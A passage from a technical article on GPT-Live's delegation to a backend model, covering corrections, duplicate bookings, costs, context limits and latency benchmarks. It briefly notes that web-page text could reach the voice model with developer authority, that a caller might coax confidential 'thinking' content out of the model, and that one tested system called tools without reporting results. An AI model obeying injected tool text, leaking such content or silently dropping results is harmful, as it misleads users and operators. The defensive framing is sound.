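The user who asked about the train could also ask for a hotel near the station before the first search finishes. Each delegation has an identifier, so the application can match each answer to the right request even if the hotel search finishes first.

The backend can also make several function calls at once within one delegation. If a caller asks which of three branches has an appointment on Friday, the backend could request all three calendars together. It shouldn't request a booking at the same time, because the booking depends on what the calendars show. OpenAI lets developers turn off simultaneous function calls, and advises those moving from its older voice interface to do so at first. Answers may then take longer, but developers have fewer overlapping actions to track.

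### When the user changes their mind

Callers often correct themselves while the backend is working. Interrupting GPT-Live's speech doesn't stop that work, and neither does an instruction from the application to stop talking about a request. The backend continues until it finishes or is canceled.

In OpenAI's restaurant test, a caller asks for a table for two at 7 p.m. on "August 7—sorry, August 6", under the name Maya. To pass, the system must make exactly one reservation, with the right date, time, name and number of guests, and confirm it only after the booking has succeeded. The test checks the function call and the reservation record as well as what GPT-Live says.

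How to deal with the correction depends on how far the work has gone. OpenAI's migration guide describes the possibilities for an appointment that moves from Thursday to Friday. The same approach applied to Maya's table gives:

| Situation when the correction arrives | What the application should do |
|---|---|
| The backend hasn't started | Ask it for 6 August only |
| The backend is checking 7 August | Make 6 August the current request, then cancel the old check or ignore its result |
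| The backend has asked to book 7 August, but the application hasn't done so | Refuse the booking and tell the backend that it was skipped |
| The restaurant has a booking for 7 August | Check its status and deal with it before trying to book 6 August |

In the test, the correction follows the wrong date almost immediately, so the backend should normally get both dates together. But if a caller paused after "August 7" and GPT-Live delegated as quickly as it did in the September test call, the backend could already be working with the wrong date when the caller said "sorry".

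OpenAI recommends giving each changed request a new version number. The request for 7 August would be version 1 and the request for 6 August would be version 2. When a result arrives, the application checks its version and discards anything from version 1, so GPT-Live doesn't offer Maya a table on the wrong night.

That check comes too late to prevent a wrong booking. Suppose the backend books 7 August while the caller is making her correction. The application discards the result as out of date, but the restaurant still has the booking. In OpenAI's sample code, GPT-Live would receive no message about the booking, so the caller wouldn't find out. The application therefore also needs to check the version immediately before it makes the booking, and to record completed actions even when it doesn't announce their results.

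Confirmation gives further protection. Rowan, the appointment assistant in the migration guide, has to get the caller's agreement to an exact slot before the backend books it. If the caller then changes the date, time zone or slot, the earlier agreement no longer counts and the backend has to check availability again. The single-request restaurant test has no confirmation step, so the system has to get the date right from one sentence.

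Maya can end up with two tables even if she never changes her mind. The restaurant might record her reservation but lose its connection before the application receives the result. If the application treats the booking as failed and tries again, it books a second table. OpenAI tells developers to check whether the first attempt worked before retrying. Giving every action its own identifier also helps the application recognize work it has already done, including after a dropped call. If the application still can't determine what happened, GPT-Live should tell Maya that the booking is unconfirmed.

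A repeated hand-over can cause the same problem. The application should record each delegation's identifier so that it doesn't start the same one twice. But two delegations with different identifiers may be about the same table, as they were in the September test call, so the application also has to compare the tasks. OpenAI also suggests testing calls with an echo, which could make one request sound like two. Its other test recordings include some with background noise over the corrected date and some with part of the request missing.

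If the caller says "cancel that", the backend has to check whether it can still stop the work, and GPT-Live shouldn't report a cancellation until it has succeeded. Work may also continue after the caller hangs up. An application that allows this has to save each task's status so that the next call doesn't start the task again.

Getting this wrong in a web search usually does little harm. A user who asked about Sunday's trains might hear about Saturday's and have to ask again. A duplicate payment or a cancelled appointment is harder to fix. These risks became more relevant to ChatGPT in September, when OpenAI connected voice conversations to plugins for other apps. OpenAI's advice to developers shows that it knows about the problem, but it hasn't published how ChatGPT itself tracks corrections or prevents duplicate actions.

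### What a ten-minute call costs

ChatGPT users pay through their subscriptions, if at all, but developers pay separately for the voice model, the backend and its tools. OpenAI bills the voice model by the second, at $0.05 a minute. GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI opened to developers on 19 November, costs the same as GPT-Live-1.

OpenAI also added a cheaper standby mode for both voice models in November. 自由時報 reports that developers can set the voice model to pause after 5 to 60 seconds of silence from both sides. It stays connected and resumes when someone speaks. Standby costs $0.02 a minute, so a ten-minute call with three minutes on standby would cost $0.41 for voice instead of $0.50.

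The backend charge depends on how many tokens the backend model reads and writes. In OpenAI's recorded restaurant call, it read 2,374 tokens and wrote 105 during 42 seconds of voice use. As a rough estimate, a ten-minute call at the same rate would use about 34,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens.

Suppose the caller's questions also require five web searches. OpenAI charges one cent for each search, plus the usual token price for the text it returns. If each search returns 8,000 tokens, the backend reads another 40,000 tokens. The table uses prices from OpenAI's latest list for GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra, and from a slightly earlier list for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. It assumes the voice model is active throughout.

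| Backend | Price per million tokens, input / output | Voice | Backend work without searches | Five searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.004 | $0.054 | $0.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $0.50 | $0.04 | $0.09 | $0.63 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.50 | $0.08 | $0.13 | $0.71 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.50 | $0.33 | $0.37 | $1.20 |

With Luna, the voice model accounts for about 90% of the cost, so a developer would save little by delegating less often. With Astra, the backend and its searches account for more than half the cost, so needless hand-overs are more expensive.

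The cost of a real call could differ a lot from this estimate. As a call gets longer, the backend may have to read more of the conversation each time, although OpenAI gives a large discount on text it has recently processed and can reuse. The restaurant booking also needed very little reasoning. OpenAI bills reasoning as output, so a hard question that took 20,000 tokens of reasoning would add one cent to the call with Luna and 80 cents with Astra.

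Other tools have their own charges. A file search costs a quarter of a cent, and the smallest container for running code costs three cents for a 20-minute session. A developer who uses client delegation with another company's model pays that company's prices plus OpenAI's charge for the voice.

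## How the result gets back into the conversation

When the search for tomorrow's trains finishes, the backend has the result as text, and the voice model may be in the middle of a sentence about a wool jumper. The text has to enter the voice model's context, which is everything the model can use when it produces its next sound. GPT-Live then has to choose when to mention the result and how to word it.

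### Three kinds of message

In the developer version, an application can add text to a running conversation in three ways:

| Message | What it is for | Example from OpenAI's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | Something GPT-Live should say aloud, in its own words | "Your appointment is confirmed for Thursday at 2:00 PM" |
| Thinking | Facts or progress that GPT-Live can use later but shouldn't announce | "Checking Thursday availability. No appointment has been booked." |
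| Instructions | Directions about behaviour, which can interrupt GPT-Live while it is speaking | "Stop speaking about that request." |

Each message can contain up to 500 tokens, which is roughly 375 English words or two and a half minutes of speech. That is plenty for a spoken answer but too little for a research report. An application can send several messages about the same delegation, and OpenAI advises developers to write each one so that it makes sense on its own.

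With client delegation, the application can tie a message to a particular task. With Responses delegation, the application can send only general messages, such as an instruction to change the subject. OpenAI's service returns the results, but OpenAI doesn't say which kind of message the service uses to return them.

A thinking message is silent, but OpenAI's *Fork WebSocket*, a reference page for developers, warns that it can influence later speech and is "not a secrecy boundary". If a hotel used GPT-Live to answer calls and a thinking message included the lowest price the manager would accept, a persistent caller might get GPT-Live to reveal it.

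Instructions stay in the history even when GPT-Live shortens it, and they also go to the backend with later delegations. LiveKit notes that developers can add to the context but can't change or delete what's already there, so the application has to add a new instruction to lift a temporary one. OpenAI tells developers to write instructions themselves and to send tool results as facts. Otherwise, text from a web page could reach the voice model with the same authority as the developer's instructions.

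### From the backend's text to a spoken sentence

Suppose a caller asks a developer's travel assistant about tomorrow's trains, and the backend returns this text: "Trains to the coast are running tomorrow. The first leaves at 9:42. After 4 p.m., buses replace them." The application checks that the caller hasn't switched to another day and sends the text as commentary.

The text enters GPT-Live's context gradually. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, the application gets a receipt when the session reaches the estimated end of the added text. The receipt confirms only that the text has arrived. GPT-Live still has to say something, and the caller's device has to play the audio.

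OpenAI hasn't said whether ChatGPT, where delegated work also runs apart from the live audio, uses the same three kinds of message.

OpenAI trained GPT-Live to paraphrase commentary, so the backend can write plain notes and the voice model can fit them to the conversation. If the caller has just said she finishes work at five, a good reply would begin with the buses. But GPT-Live might also turn "9:42" into "about quarter to ten", and a caller who took that literally would miss the train by three minutes. Or it might say only that the trains are running and leave out that they stop at 4 p.m.

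OpenAI hasn't published how often GPT-Live makes such mistakes. It tests spoken answers to hesitant requests by scoring how well they match the intended answer, but a misheard request or a backend error could also lower the score. In its guide to testing voice agents, OpenAI tells developers to check separately whether GPT-Live "accurately communicated the verified result".

GPT-Live may also start to reply before it has used the whole update. The sentence about the buses comes last in the travel assistant's text, so an early reply could leave it out even if GPT-Live paraphrased everything else perfectly. Keeping messages short and putting any exception near the beginning should reduce this risk.

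The caller may also never hear the answer. She might interrupt with another question just as GPT-Live begins, or OpenAI's moderation system might cut GPT-Live off mid-answer without ending the call. In both cases, the backend records the task as finished. The developer version doesn't signal when a spoken answer ends, so the application has to track the transcript and the audio player to work out what the caller heard. If she misses a booking confirmation, she might assume the booking failed and make another one elsewhere.

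OpenAI recommends playing a recording when the exact wording matters, as with a legal notice. The developer version accepts clips of up to 30 seconds. While a clip plays, GPT-Live stops speaking and the service discards anything the caller says. The application then has to tell GPT-Live what the clip contained so that the model doesn't repeat it.

Developers can also hold back GPT-Live's audio until they have checked it, which delays every checked reply. Or they can let it play, compare the transcript with the backend's text and send a correction if a figure is wrong, though the caller will already have heard the mistake.

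### What the voice model remembers

In the developer version, GPT-Live's context window can hold at most 128,000 tokens at once, including its instructions, the text of the conversation and audio tokens that don't appear in the transcript. A call can therefore fill the window much sooner than you would expect from the length of its transcript.

During the call, OpenAI's service summarizes older parts of the conversation in the background. When the context window is more than 90% full, at about 115,000 tokens, the service starts a fresh copy of the voice model within the same call. The new copy gets the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, about 7% of what the previous copy held. This history consists of recent messages and, if one is ready, a summary of older ones. Sixteen results of the maximum length would nearly fill the 8,192 tokens.

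A summary could keep the fact that trains are running but leave out the replacement buses. If the caller then asked about the evening, GPT-Live might treat the summary as still current and answer from it without delegating again. The full result may still exist in the application or the backend, but GPT-Live can't use it unless the application sends it again or a new delegation returns it.

The same 8,192-token limit applies when a developer starts a new call with the text of an earlier one. OpenAI hasn't published the corresponding figures for ChatGPT.

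### Repeating the backend's text exactly

Other laboratories have published more detail about how they return results to a full-duplex model. *A Frontend-Backend Architecture for Tool Calls in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Hu, Deng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes a system that inserts the backend's answer into the voice model's text stream. The researchers trained the voice model to repeat the answer word for word rather than paraphrase it freely. A separate speech model then reads the words aloud.

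The voice model requests help with a delegation token, much as GPT-Live does. In the training examples, the hand-over follows a fixed timeline:

| Time after the user stops speaking | Event |
|---|---|
| About 0.64 s | The voice model produces the token and begins a short phrase such as "Give me a moment" |
| About 1.6 s | The phrase ends, and a second token marks the point at which the transcript goes to the backend |
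| About 2.6 s | The backend's answer enters the text stream, and the voice model starts to repeat it |

An ordinary reply in the training data starts after 0.32 seconds. Hu and colleagues doubled this delay for hand-overs because the extra time made the token more reliable. The short phrase also gives the speech recognizer time to finish the transcript. In use, the backend can take more than a second to answer, and the voice model stays silent until it does. A user who asked about a wool jumper during that wait would get no reply until the answer arrived, whereas GPT-Live can keep talking.

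Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the hand-over with spoken versions of requests from a standard test of tool use. The voice model produced the token for 92.0% to 97.2% of requests that needed a tool, depending on the type of request. The achievable hand-over rate is therefore far above the 11.0% that Chen and colleagues measured, but the NVIDIA test used fluent synthetic speech rather than recordings of hesitant people.

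The system also correctly refused 81.2% of requests for which the available tools were irrelevant, compared with 90.8% for OpenAI's older GPT-realtime model. Some of the system's performance is due to the backend, since its score was only 76.7% with a smaller one. When the voice model hands over a request by mistake, a good backend can explain in ordinary words that no tool applies, and the voice model repeats the explanation.

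Exact repetition should preserve details such as the 9:42 train and the replacement buses, because the voice model isn't allowed to reword them. A developer can also check the answer before anyone hears it. But Hu and colleagues don't report how often the copy was exact, and they scored the text rather than the final audio.

If the voice model simply repeats the backend's text, the backend has to write text that is ready to be spoken. With the same voice model, replacing a small backend with a larger one raised the conciseness score from 65.7% to 77.6% and the score for how well the text suited speech from 85.6% to 93.0%. A voice model that only repeats the text also can't adapt the answer to something the user said during the search.

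The system often filled a speaker's pauses with remarks such as "Okay, I am here." On the 100 recordings of hesitant speech in Full-Duplex-Bench v3, it interrupted the speaker 51% of the time with its larger backend, compared with 13.5% for GPT-realtime. It completed 48% of the tasks, compared with 61% for GPT-realtime. Training for tool use seems to have made the voice model more likely to talk during pauses. In a separate test, it started talking during 68.2% of them, but only 53.2% when Hu and colleagues left the tool examples out of its training. They suggest adding more training data with natural pauses.

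Long tasks were another weak point. In simulated customer service, the system completed 72% of airline tasks, compared with 54% for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2. But it did worse than GPT-realtime-2 in IT support (56.3% to 75%) and human resources for medical staff (49.4% to 69.9%), where some tasks needed six to eight successful tool calls in a row.

It was also slow, because it waits for the complete answer before repeating any of it. With the larger backend, the median time to a reply other than a holding phrase was 3.14 seconds, about twice that of GPT-realtime-2. Hu and colleagues hadn't tried to optimize the software for speed.

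### Sending hints while the user is still speaking

The Japanese company Sakana AI removed the wait. *KAME* (Kuroki, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, which sends the user's words to the backend as they arrive. The backend drafts a full answer from the unfinished question and replaces it with a new draft every 100 to 500 milliseconds. The voice model receives these drafts as hints, and the newest takes priority because it reflects more of the question.

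Suppose a user asks why the Roman Empire fell in the west but survived in the east. After the first few words, the backend might draft a general account of Rome's decline. By the end of the question, its draft would compare the two halves of the empire. If the voice model has already begun to answer from the first draft, it must then revise its answer. Kuroki and colleagues observed KAME correcting itself this way while speaking.

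Training it required conversations with drafts that improved over time. These don't exist naturally, so another language model wrote the drafts. Until half of the user's words had appeared, that model guessed from the conversation alone. After that, it was also given the real answer and allowed to use more and more of it. Once the question was complete, the real answer became the draft.

They compared KAME with Moshi, on which they built it, and with a cascaded system called Unmute. An AI judge scored the answers out of 10 on spoken questions about reasoning, science and the humanities:

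| System | Average score | Median delay before speech |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi alone | 2.05 | 0.0 s |
| KAME with GPT-4.1 | 6.43 | 0.0 s |
| Unmute with GPT-4.1 | 7.70 | 2.1 s |

A median of zero means that at least half the time, KAME began to answer before the question ended. The backend's last drafts scored 7.79 when Kuroki and colleagues gave them directly to the judge, so the backend had produced good answers and KAME lost quality mainly by starting too soon. Making KAME wait briefly improved its scores, but the benefit shrank with longer delays, perhaps because the training data contained few long pauses.

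KAME has no hand-off ceiling because it consults the backend on every question, with no need to decide whether to delegate. But it also calls the backend several times during a sentence, even for small talk. Its drafts came from a language model's own knowledge, so they were easy to discard. A web search is harder to repeat several times a second, and a booking made from half a sentence could do real damage. GPT-Live's single result arrives later, but it is usually based on a complete question, and the user is less likely to hear the answer change partway through.

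### Adding retrieved text to the voice model's input

*MoshiRAG* (Chien, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) came closer to GPT-Live's approach. Its voice model, also based on Moshi, produces a token when it needs information and starts its reply with something general. Meanwhile, a language model or search engine supplies a short reference text. The voice model then continues in its own words.

Moshi processes sound in 12.5 steps a second. At each step, MoshiRAG adds a piece of the reference text to the numbers that represent the sound. At one token per step, a text of 250 tokens would take 20 seconds to enter, far too long for a normal reply. Chien and colleagues therefore compress the text to a quarter of its length, which cuts the time to about five seconds.

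Chien and colleagues measured how often the reference text was correct and how often the spoken answer was. The difference is a rough measure of the accuracy lost between reading and speaking, which OpenAI hasn't reported for GPT-Live. On general-knowledge questions, the spoken answers were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the text. The gap was larger on HaluEval, a harder set of questions for which the researchers supplied verified reference texts. Those texts were correct 97.2% of the time, but the spoken answers were correct only 65.1% of the time.

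The loss was also large in mathematics. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, 66.2% of the reference texts had the right answer, but only 33.9% of the spoken replies did. When the backend summarized its working first, the spoken score rose to 51.2%. Chien and colleagues suspect that long calculations full of numbers and symbols are hard for the voice model to absorb. This supports OpenAI's advice to send GPT-Live a few relevant facts and keep long tool output in the backend.

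MoshiRAG also depends on a fast backend. Its accuracy fell sharply when the reference took more than 1.5 seconds to arrive. The model typically says the key word of its answer about three seconds after the question, so a late reference may arrive after that word. Many web searches and most difficult reasoning take longer. GPT-Live can instead return to the question when the result is ready.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how text enters GPT-Live internally. The receipts for added messages give estimated start and end times, which suggests that the text is spread over part of the session, as in MoshiRAG. That would also explain why GPT-Live can begin to reply before it has used a whole message.

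*Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Mindlogic designed to avoid both the compression and the gradual delivery. It inserts the backend's full text into the voice model's history all at once. The model has 80 milliseconds to process each step of a conversation. Reading 256 tokens and producing the next piece of speech took 62 milliseconds, so the user would hear no gap. With 600 tokens, it took 86 milliseconds, slightly too long.

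The table compares the two systems. Each cell gives the share of correct reference texts, followed by the share of correct spoken answers.

| Test | MoshiRAG | Context Spanning |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 73.7% / 69.6% | 71.5% / 68.9% |
| Web Questions (general knowledge) | 71.5% / 67.2% | 67.7% / 59.1% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 74.1% / 55.0% | 86.0% / 81.1% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 66.2% / 33.9% | 70.4% / 62.5% |

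Context Spanning lost much less than MoshiRAG in arithmetic, where a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong, but it lost more on Web Questions. Go and colleagues conclude that their approach preserves information "without losing any detail", but this is true only of the text given to the voice model, which can still get the answer wrong when it speaks. The two systems also use different backends and differently trained voice models, so the method of insertion may not explain the whole difference.

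Inserted text also takes up memory. Chien and colleagues decided against it for this reason, even though it gave more accurate answers in their tests. In Context Spanning, each token takes up as much of the history as 80 milliseconds of conversation, so a 250-token result takes up as much as 20 seconds. Go and colleagues trained their model on stretches of up to four minutes, which a dozen such results would fill.

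## What the listener waits for, and how long

Someone who asks GPT-Live about tomorrow's trains first waits for any sound, which shows that the model has heard the question. Then they wait for the first words that answer it, such as "Yes, they're running". Finally, they wait for the task to be finished, which happens when they have heard the whole answer or, for a booking, when they know it has gone through.

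An acknowledgement such as "let me check" shortens only the first of these waits. The voice model can say it before the backend model has done any work.

### OpenAI's latency figures

In September 2026, OpenAI published the turn-taking latency of GPT-Live-1 alongside that of two earlier, turn-based voice models for developers:

| Model | Time from the end of the user's turn to the start of the reply |
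|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 0.798 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 1.41 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.63 s |

GPT-Live-1 takes about half as long to start talking as GPT-Realtime-2. People are faster still. The most common gap between speakers is under 0.2 seconds, according to research on ten languages cited in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026).

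The measurement ends when the reply starts, whatever the reply contains. OpenAI names the backend it used in its tests of completed tasks but lists none for this test, so the figure probably involves little or no delegation. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it measured when the sound left its servers or when it reached the listener.

OpenAI's guide to testing voice agents measures response latency in a similar way and counts a holding phrase as a response. In the sample restaurant call, latency averaged 1.51 seconds over three replies, of which two were promises to check and the third was a goodbye. After the caller gave the last details of her booking, she waited 1.8 seconds to hear "Checking that now" and 5.1 seconds to hear the confirmation.

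The guide also recommends measuring silence while the backend works. It puts the longest such silence in this call at 1.7 seconds, although the transcript shows a 2.7-second gap between "Checking that now" and the confirmation. The measurement presumably ends when the backend finishes, even if the caller is still waiting.

### Adding up the wait

For a question that GPT-Live hands over, the time to useful answer is roughly a sum:

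time to useful answer = deciding + preparing context + backend thinking + tool calls + returning the result + starting to speak

Here is how that might look for the question about the trains if the web search takes six seconds. The figures are hypothetical.

| Time after the question | Work in the background | What the user hears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | The voice model delegates | Nothing |
| 0.7 s | The backend has the context and starts thinking | Nothing |
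| 1.2 s | The backend is still thinking | "Let me check." |
| 1.5 s | The search starts | The end of the acknowledgement |
| 3.0 s | The search continues | An answer about the wool jumper |
| 7.5 s | The search ends and the backend reads the results | Nothing |
| 8.5 s | The backend sends its answer | Nothing |
| 8.8 s | The answer reaches the voice model | Nothing |
| 9.2 s | The task is almost finished | "Yes, the trains are running…" |

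The delays add up to 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.8 + 6.0 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 9.2 seconds. If GPT-Live takes five seconds to explain the timetable and the replacement buses, the user has the full answer after about 14 seconds. An acknowledgement at 0.6 seconds instead of 1.2 would halve the turn-taking latency, but the answer would not arrive any sooner.

Chatting during the search makes the wait more pleasant but can lengthen it. If GPT-Live is still explaining how to dry a jumper when the search result about trains arrives, it has to finish or break off before it can share the result.

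A single slow step can account for nearly all of the wait. *Local or Escalate?* (2026) describes a speech model that runs on the user's device and sends some questions to a remote expert model. In one trivia session, the request to GPT-5.5 took 102.4 of the 104.2 seconds before the answer. In another, the expert model took only 1.8 seconds, but the local model ran for 232.7 seconds before calling it. These were extreme cases, and both waits were too long for an acknowledgement to fill.

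Deciding whether to escalate normally takes little time if the voice model does it as part of its own processing. The local model's decision comes from a small calculation on its internal state. GPT-Live's delegation token should also add little delay, since the voice model produces it directly. Asking a separate language model whether to escalate would add a request to every turn, including those that need no help.

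### Tests by outsiders

The network company Agora timed ChatGPT on 9 July, the day after GPT-Live launched. Its engineers played recorded English speech to an iPhone through an artificial mouth and recorded the replies, with 30 trials for each condition (*OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It*, 2026). Agora discloses that it sells technology for fast voice connections.

GPT-Live took about 1.1 seconds to make its first sound, compared with about five seconds for Standard Voice Mode. It was only 0.2 seconds faster than Advanced Voice Mode, but much more consistent. Nine out of ten GPT-Live replies began no later than about 0.1 seconds after the median, while one in ten Advanced replies took more than 2.3 seconds.

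A poor connection also slowed GPT-Live less than Advanced. When Agora discarded 10% of the data packets sent from the phone, the median delay grew by 0.3 seconds for GPT-Live and by 2.4 seconds for Advanced.

Agora points out that GPT-Live's first sound may be an acknowledgement. It proposes timing the acknowledgement, the start of the real answer and the end of that answer separately, but its July test timed only the first, so it doesn't report how long delegated answers take. Agora's engineers had the impression that GPT-Live left no dead air while it worked in the background.

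Popoca Moran and colleagues, at the logistics company Freight Technologies, tested the developer version in a more demanding setting. Their voice agent negotiated freight prices in Spanish. A program played the same recorded lines to GPT-Live-1 and to two cascaded systems, one built with the framework Pipecat and the other with LiveKit. GPT-Live delegated its tool calls to GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model that also ran the conversation in the cascaded systems. Each system completed 77 calls. The times below are medians:

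| Measure | GPT-Live-1 | Pipecat | LiveKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sound | 2.13 s | 2.60 s | 3.07 s |
| First content | 2.44 s | 2.62 s | 3.09 s |
| First content, replies without a tool call | 2.15 s | 1.81 s | 2.11 s |
| First content, replies with a tool call | 3.07 s | 2.81 s | 3.23 s |
| Share of replies with a tool call | 32.9% | 65.2% | 65.1% |

GPT-Live produced its first sound 0.47 seconds sooner than Pipecat but its first content only 0.17 seconds sooner, a lead that could be due to chance. Even this lead may be overstated, because the test program ignored very short sounds and stock phrases of up to three words but could still count a longer holding phrase as content. Popoca Moran and colleagues therefore made another comparison in which, if a system spoke before a price or compensation tool had returned its result, they counted the time until that result instead. GPT-Live's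 lead fell to 0.08 seconds, again indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-Live was slower than Pipecat both in replies that used tools and in replies that didn't, yet it was faster overall. This is probably because replies with tools take longer, and GPT-Live called a tool in only a third of its replies, while Pipecat did so in two thirds. The study didn't grade the negotiations, so it doesn't show whether GPT-Live skipped necessary calls or the cascaded systems made needless ones. A voice model that fails to hand over work will look fast in any test that measures delay without checking the result.

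Pipecat had an advantage too, because it ran on the same computer as the test program, while GPT-Live's audio travelled over the internet. According to GPT-Live's timestamps, the model began to answer 0.8 seconds after the caller's line ended, which agrees with OpenAI's figure. Most of the remaining wait, about 1.37 seconds, was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service. The whole delay in Agora's test of ChatGPT was shorter than that, so the round trip must depend heavily on the connection or the setup.

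A tool call added about 0.9 seconds to GPT-Live's median response time. The tools only checked prices and recorded agreements on the tester's own computer, so delegating a web search followed by several seconds of reasoning would add much more.

### Six earlier systems

Full-Duplex-Bench v3, the test of hesitant speech that Chen and colleagues used for Duopra, also measures how long the useful answer takes to arrive. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it on six systems in April, before GPT-Live existed.

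Its 100 recordings come from 12 speakers, most of whom used built-in microphones. They ask for help with travel, money, housing or online shopping, and in 21 of the recordings they change a detail partway through. The easiest requests need one tool call and the hardest need several. The tools are simulated and answer instantly, so the delays don't include the time a real search would take.

A language model read each timed transcript and separated holding phrases from the sentence the user was waiting for. Lin and colleagues call the start of that sentence "task completion", but it corresponds to the time to useful answer. The table gives average delays after the user stopped speaking and the share of replies that began with a holding phrase:

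| System | First word | First tool call | Useful answer | Holding phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 3.95 s | 2.21 s | 4.25 s | 31.7% |
| Grok | 5.97 s | 0.63 s | 6.65 s | 44.3% |
| GPT-Realtime | 6.36 s | 3.89 s | 6.89 s | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 7.03 s | 4.61 s | 7.26 s | 8.9% |
| Ultravox | 3.88 s | 6.01 s | 8.40 s | 88.0% |
| Cascaded system | 8.78 s | 3.15 s | 10.12 s | 26.9% |

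Ultravox was the first to speak but the second slowest to give the answer. It usually said something like "let me check on that" before it called any tool, which delayed the work. GPT-Realtime, which worked in silence, spoke 2.5 seconds later than Ultravox but gave the useful answer 1.5 seconds sooner.

Gemini Live 3.1 gave the useful answer soonest, but it produced no speech in 22 of the 100 recordings. In most of those, it called tools but did not report the result. An average delay is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model gave no reply.

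OpenAI later tested GPT-Live-1 on hesitant requests but didn't publish its time to useful answer. OpenAI's figure of 0.798 seconds can't be compared with these averages because it comes from a test of turn-taking, not tool use. The nearest evidence on delegation is from Duopra, which took 4.5 seconds longer to answer when it had to delegate than when it called the services itself.

### What fills the wait

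In the developer version, GPT-Live automatically gives an acknowledgement after it delegates. With client delegation, developers can set how long it waits before doing so, and OpenAI's example uses 800 milliseconds. Any result or silent update that the application sends during the wait cancels the acknowledgement. With that setting, if a parcel lookup takes half a second, the caller can hear the delivery date without first hearing that GPT-Live will look for it.

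An update about one task also cancels pending acknowledgements for all the others. A caller who asks about a train and a hotel might hear no acknowledgement of the hotel search because an update on the train arrived first. Cancelling an acknowledgement doesn't guarantee silence, since the voice model can still speak. An application that needs silence has to control the audio playback itself.

OpenAI recommends giving the user an update during a longer task when a step finishes, when a delay matters or when the user has to answer a question. A waiting traveller learns something from "I've found the timetable and I'm checking for engineering works", but not from hearing "I'm still looking" again.

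How much the assistant should say also depends on the listener. OpenAI offers developers two sample personalities for a coding assistant that looks up a setting, and neither may invent progress. The first says "Okay, looking it up" and then stays quiet until it has the value. The second chats about what it is checking and mentions new findings as they arrive, but is told not to talk just to fill the wait.

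OpenAI's rule against guessing the result limits what GPT-Live can say while it waits. A guess would be the easiest way to offer something like an answer and would be right for many questions, but a traveller who hears "they normally run on Sundays" may end the call before the search finds the engineering works. Sakana AI's KAME runs that risk because it starts from an early draft and corrects itself while speaking.

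There is little evidence on how listeners judge these waits. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that short fillers can soften a longer wait, but they didn't ask listeners about GPT-Live. The raters who preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode judged whole conversations, so we can't tell from their preference how much the holding phrases helped.

Holding phrases do harm when they come at the wrong moment. In one of Lin and colleagues' recordings, a user was correcting the destination and date of a trip when Ultravox cut in to say it would update a passport number. Ultravox started speaking before the user had finished in 47.9% of its replies, the highest rate of any system tested. Holding phrases only partly explain this, because the cascaded system interrupted 33.0% of the time even though it used them far less.

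The technique is also older than GPT-Live. OpenAI's guide to prompting GPT-Realtime-2 recommends short spoken preambles to avoid awkward silence while that model reasons.

### Ways to cut the wait

Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that ChatGPT's voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", so their team tried to shorten every part of the delegation. When a voice session begins, before the user has asked anything, ChatGPT opens a session with the backend model and has it process the initial context. It keeps that session available for the rest of the conversation and reuses text the backend has already processed. The team also adjusted reasoning effort, the length of the backend's output, tool descriptions and the number of exchanges between model and tools. Uberti and Malkani don't report how much time any of this saved.

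In the example above, preparing the backend early could remove most of the 0.2 seconds for context and some of the 1.8 seconds for thinking, but it would not shorten the six-second search.

OpenAI does similar preparation for developers who use Responses delegation. These developers can choose a faster backend model, lower its reasoning effort or select priority processing where it is available. OpenAI advises lowering the effort only where the model still completes the task reliably. With client delegation, the developer has to keep the connections open and prepare the backend's instructions in advance.

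OpenAI advises against an extra model call just to make the backend's result sound more natural, since GPT-Live will reword it anyway. If a train search takes six seconds and a weather forecast takes two, running them at the same time instead of one after the other saves two seconds.

A client application can also send a long answer in parts. GPT-Live could say that the trains are running while the backend is still checking the evening service. The user gets a useful answer sooner but might stop listening before hearing the rest.

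Starting the search while the user is still speaking may save the most time. Suppose the user says, "Are tomorrow's trains to the coast running, because I have to be at my sister's by noon?" The application has enough information to search well before the question ends. If the search starts 1.5 seconds before the user finishes, instead of 1.5 seconds after, the useful answer comes at 6.2 seconds instead of 9.2.

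A model that searches before the speaker finishes may miss a change to the request. One speaker in Full-Duplex-Bench v3 asked for a flight to Rome and then corrected it to Milan. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished. The application can easily redo a wrong search if it detects the correction.

Calling a tool early doesn't guarantee an early answer, either. Grok called a tool before the user had finished speaking in 41.6% of cases, more often than any other system for which Lin and colleagues give a figure. It still took an average of 6.65 seconds to give the useful answer, even though the simulated tools responded instantly.

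### Using one model instead of two

A single model that calls tools while it talks could avoid the hand-off. *DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one, developed at the Chinese company StepFun with several universities. The model has 7 billion parameters and processes the conversation in steps of 160 milliseconds. At each step it takes in the user's audio, produces its own audio and can write up to ten tokens of text on a separate channel. The text can be a short plan, a tool call or a decision about whose turn it is to speak. Longer text continues in the next steps, so the model doesn't have to stop speaking.

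If a passenger says "play some Beatles songs" while the model is talking about something else, it can start the music and carry on with its sentence. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a system that turned speech into text and passed the transcript to a language model. Each cell gives the share of requests with all the right tool calls, followed by the average delay of the correct calls:

| Type of request | DuplexSLA | Speech recognition and language model |
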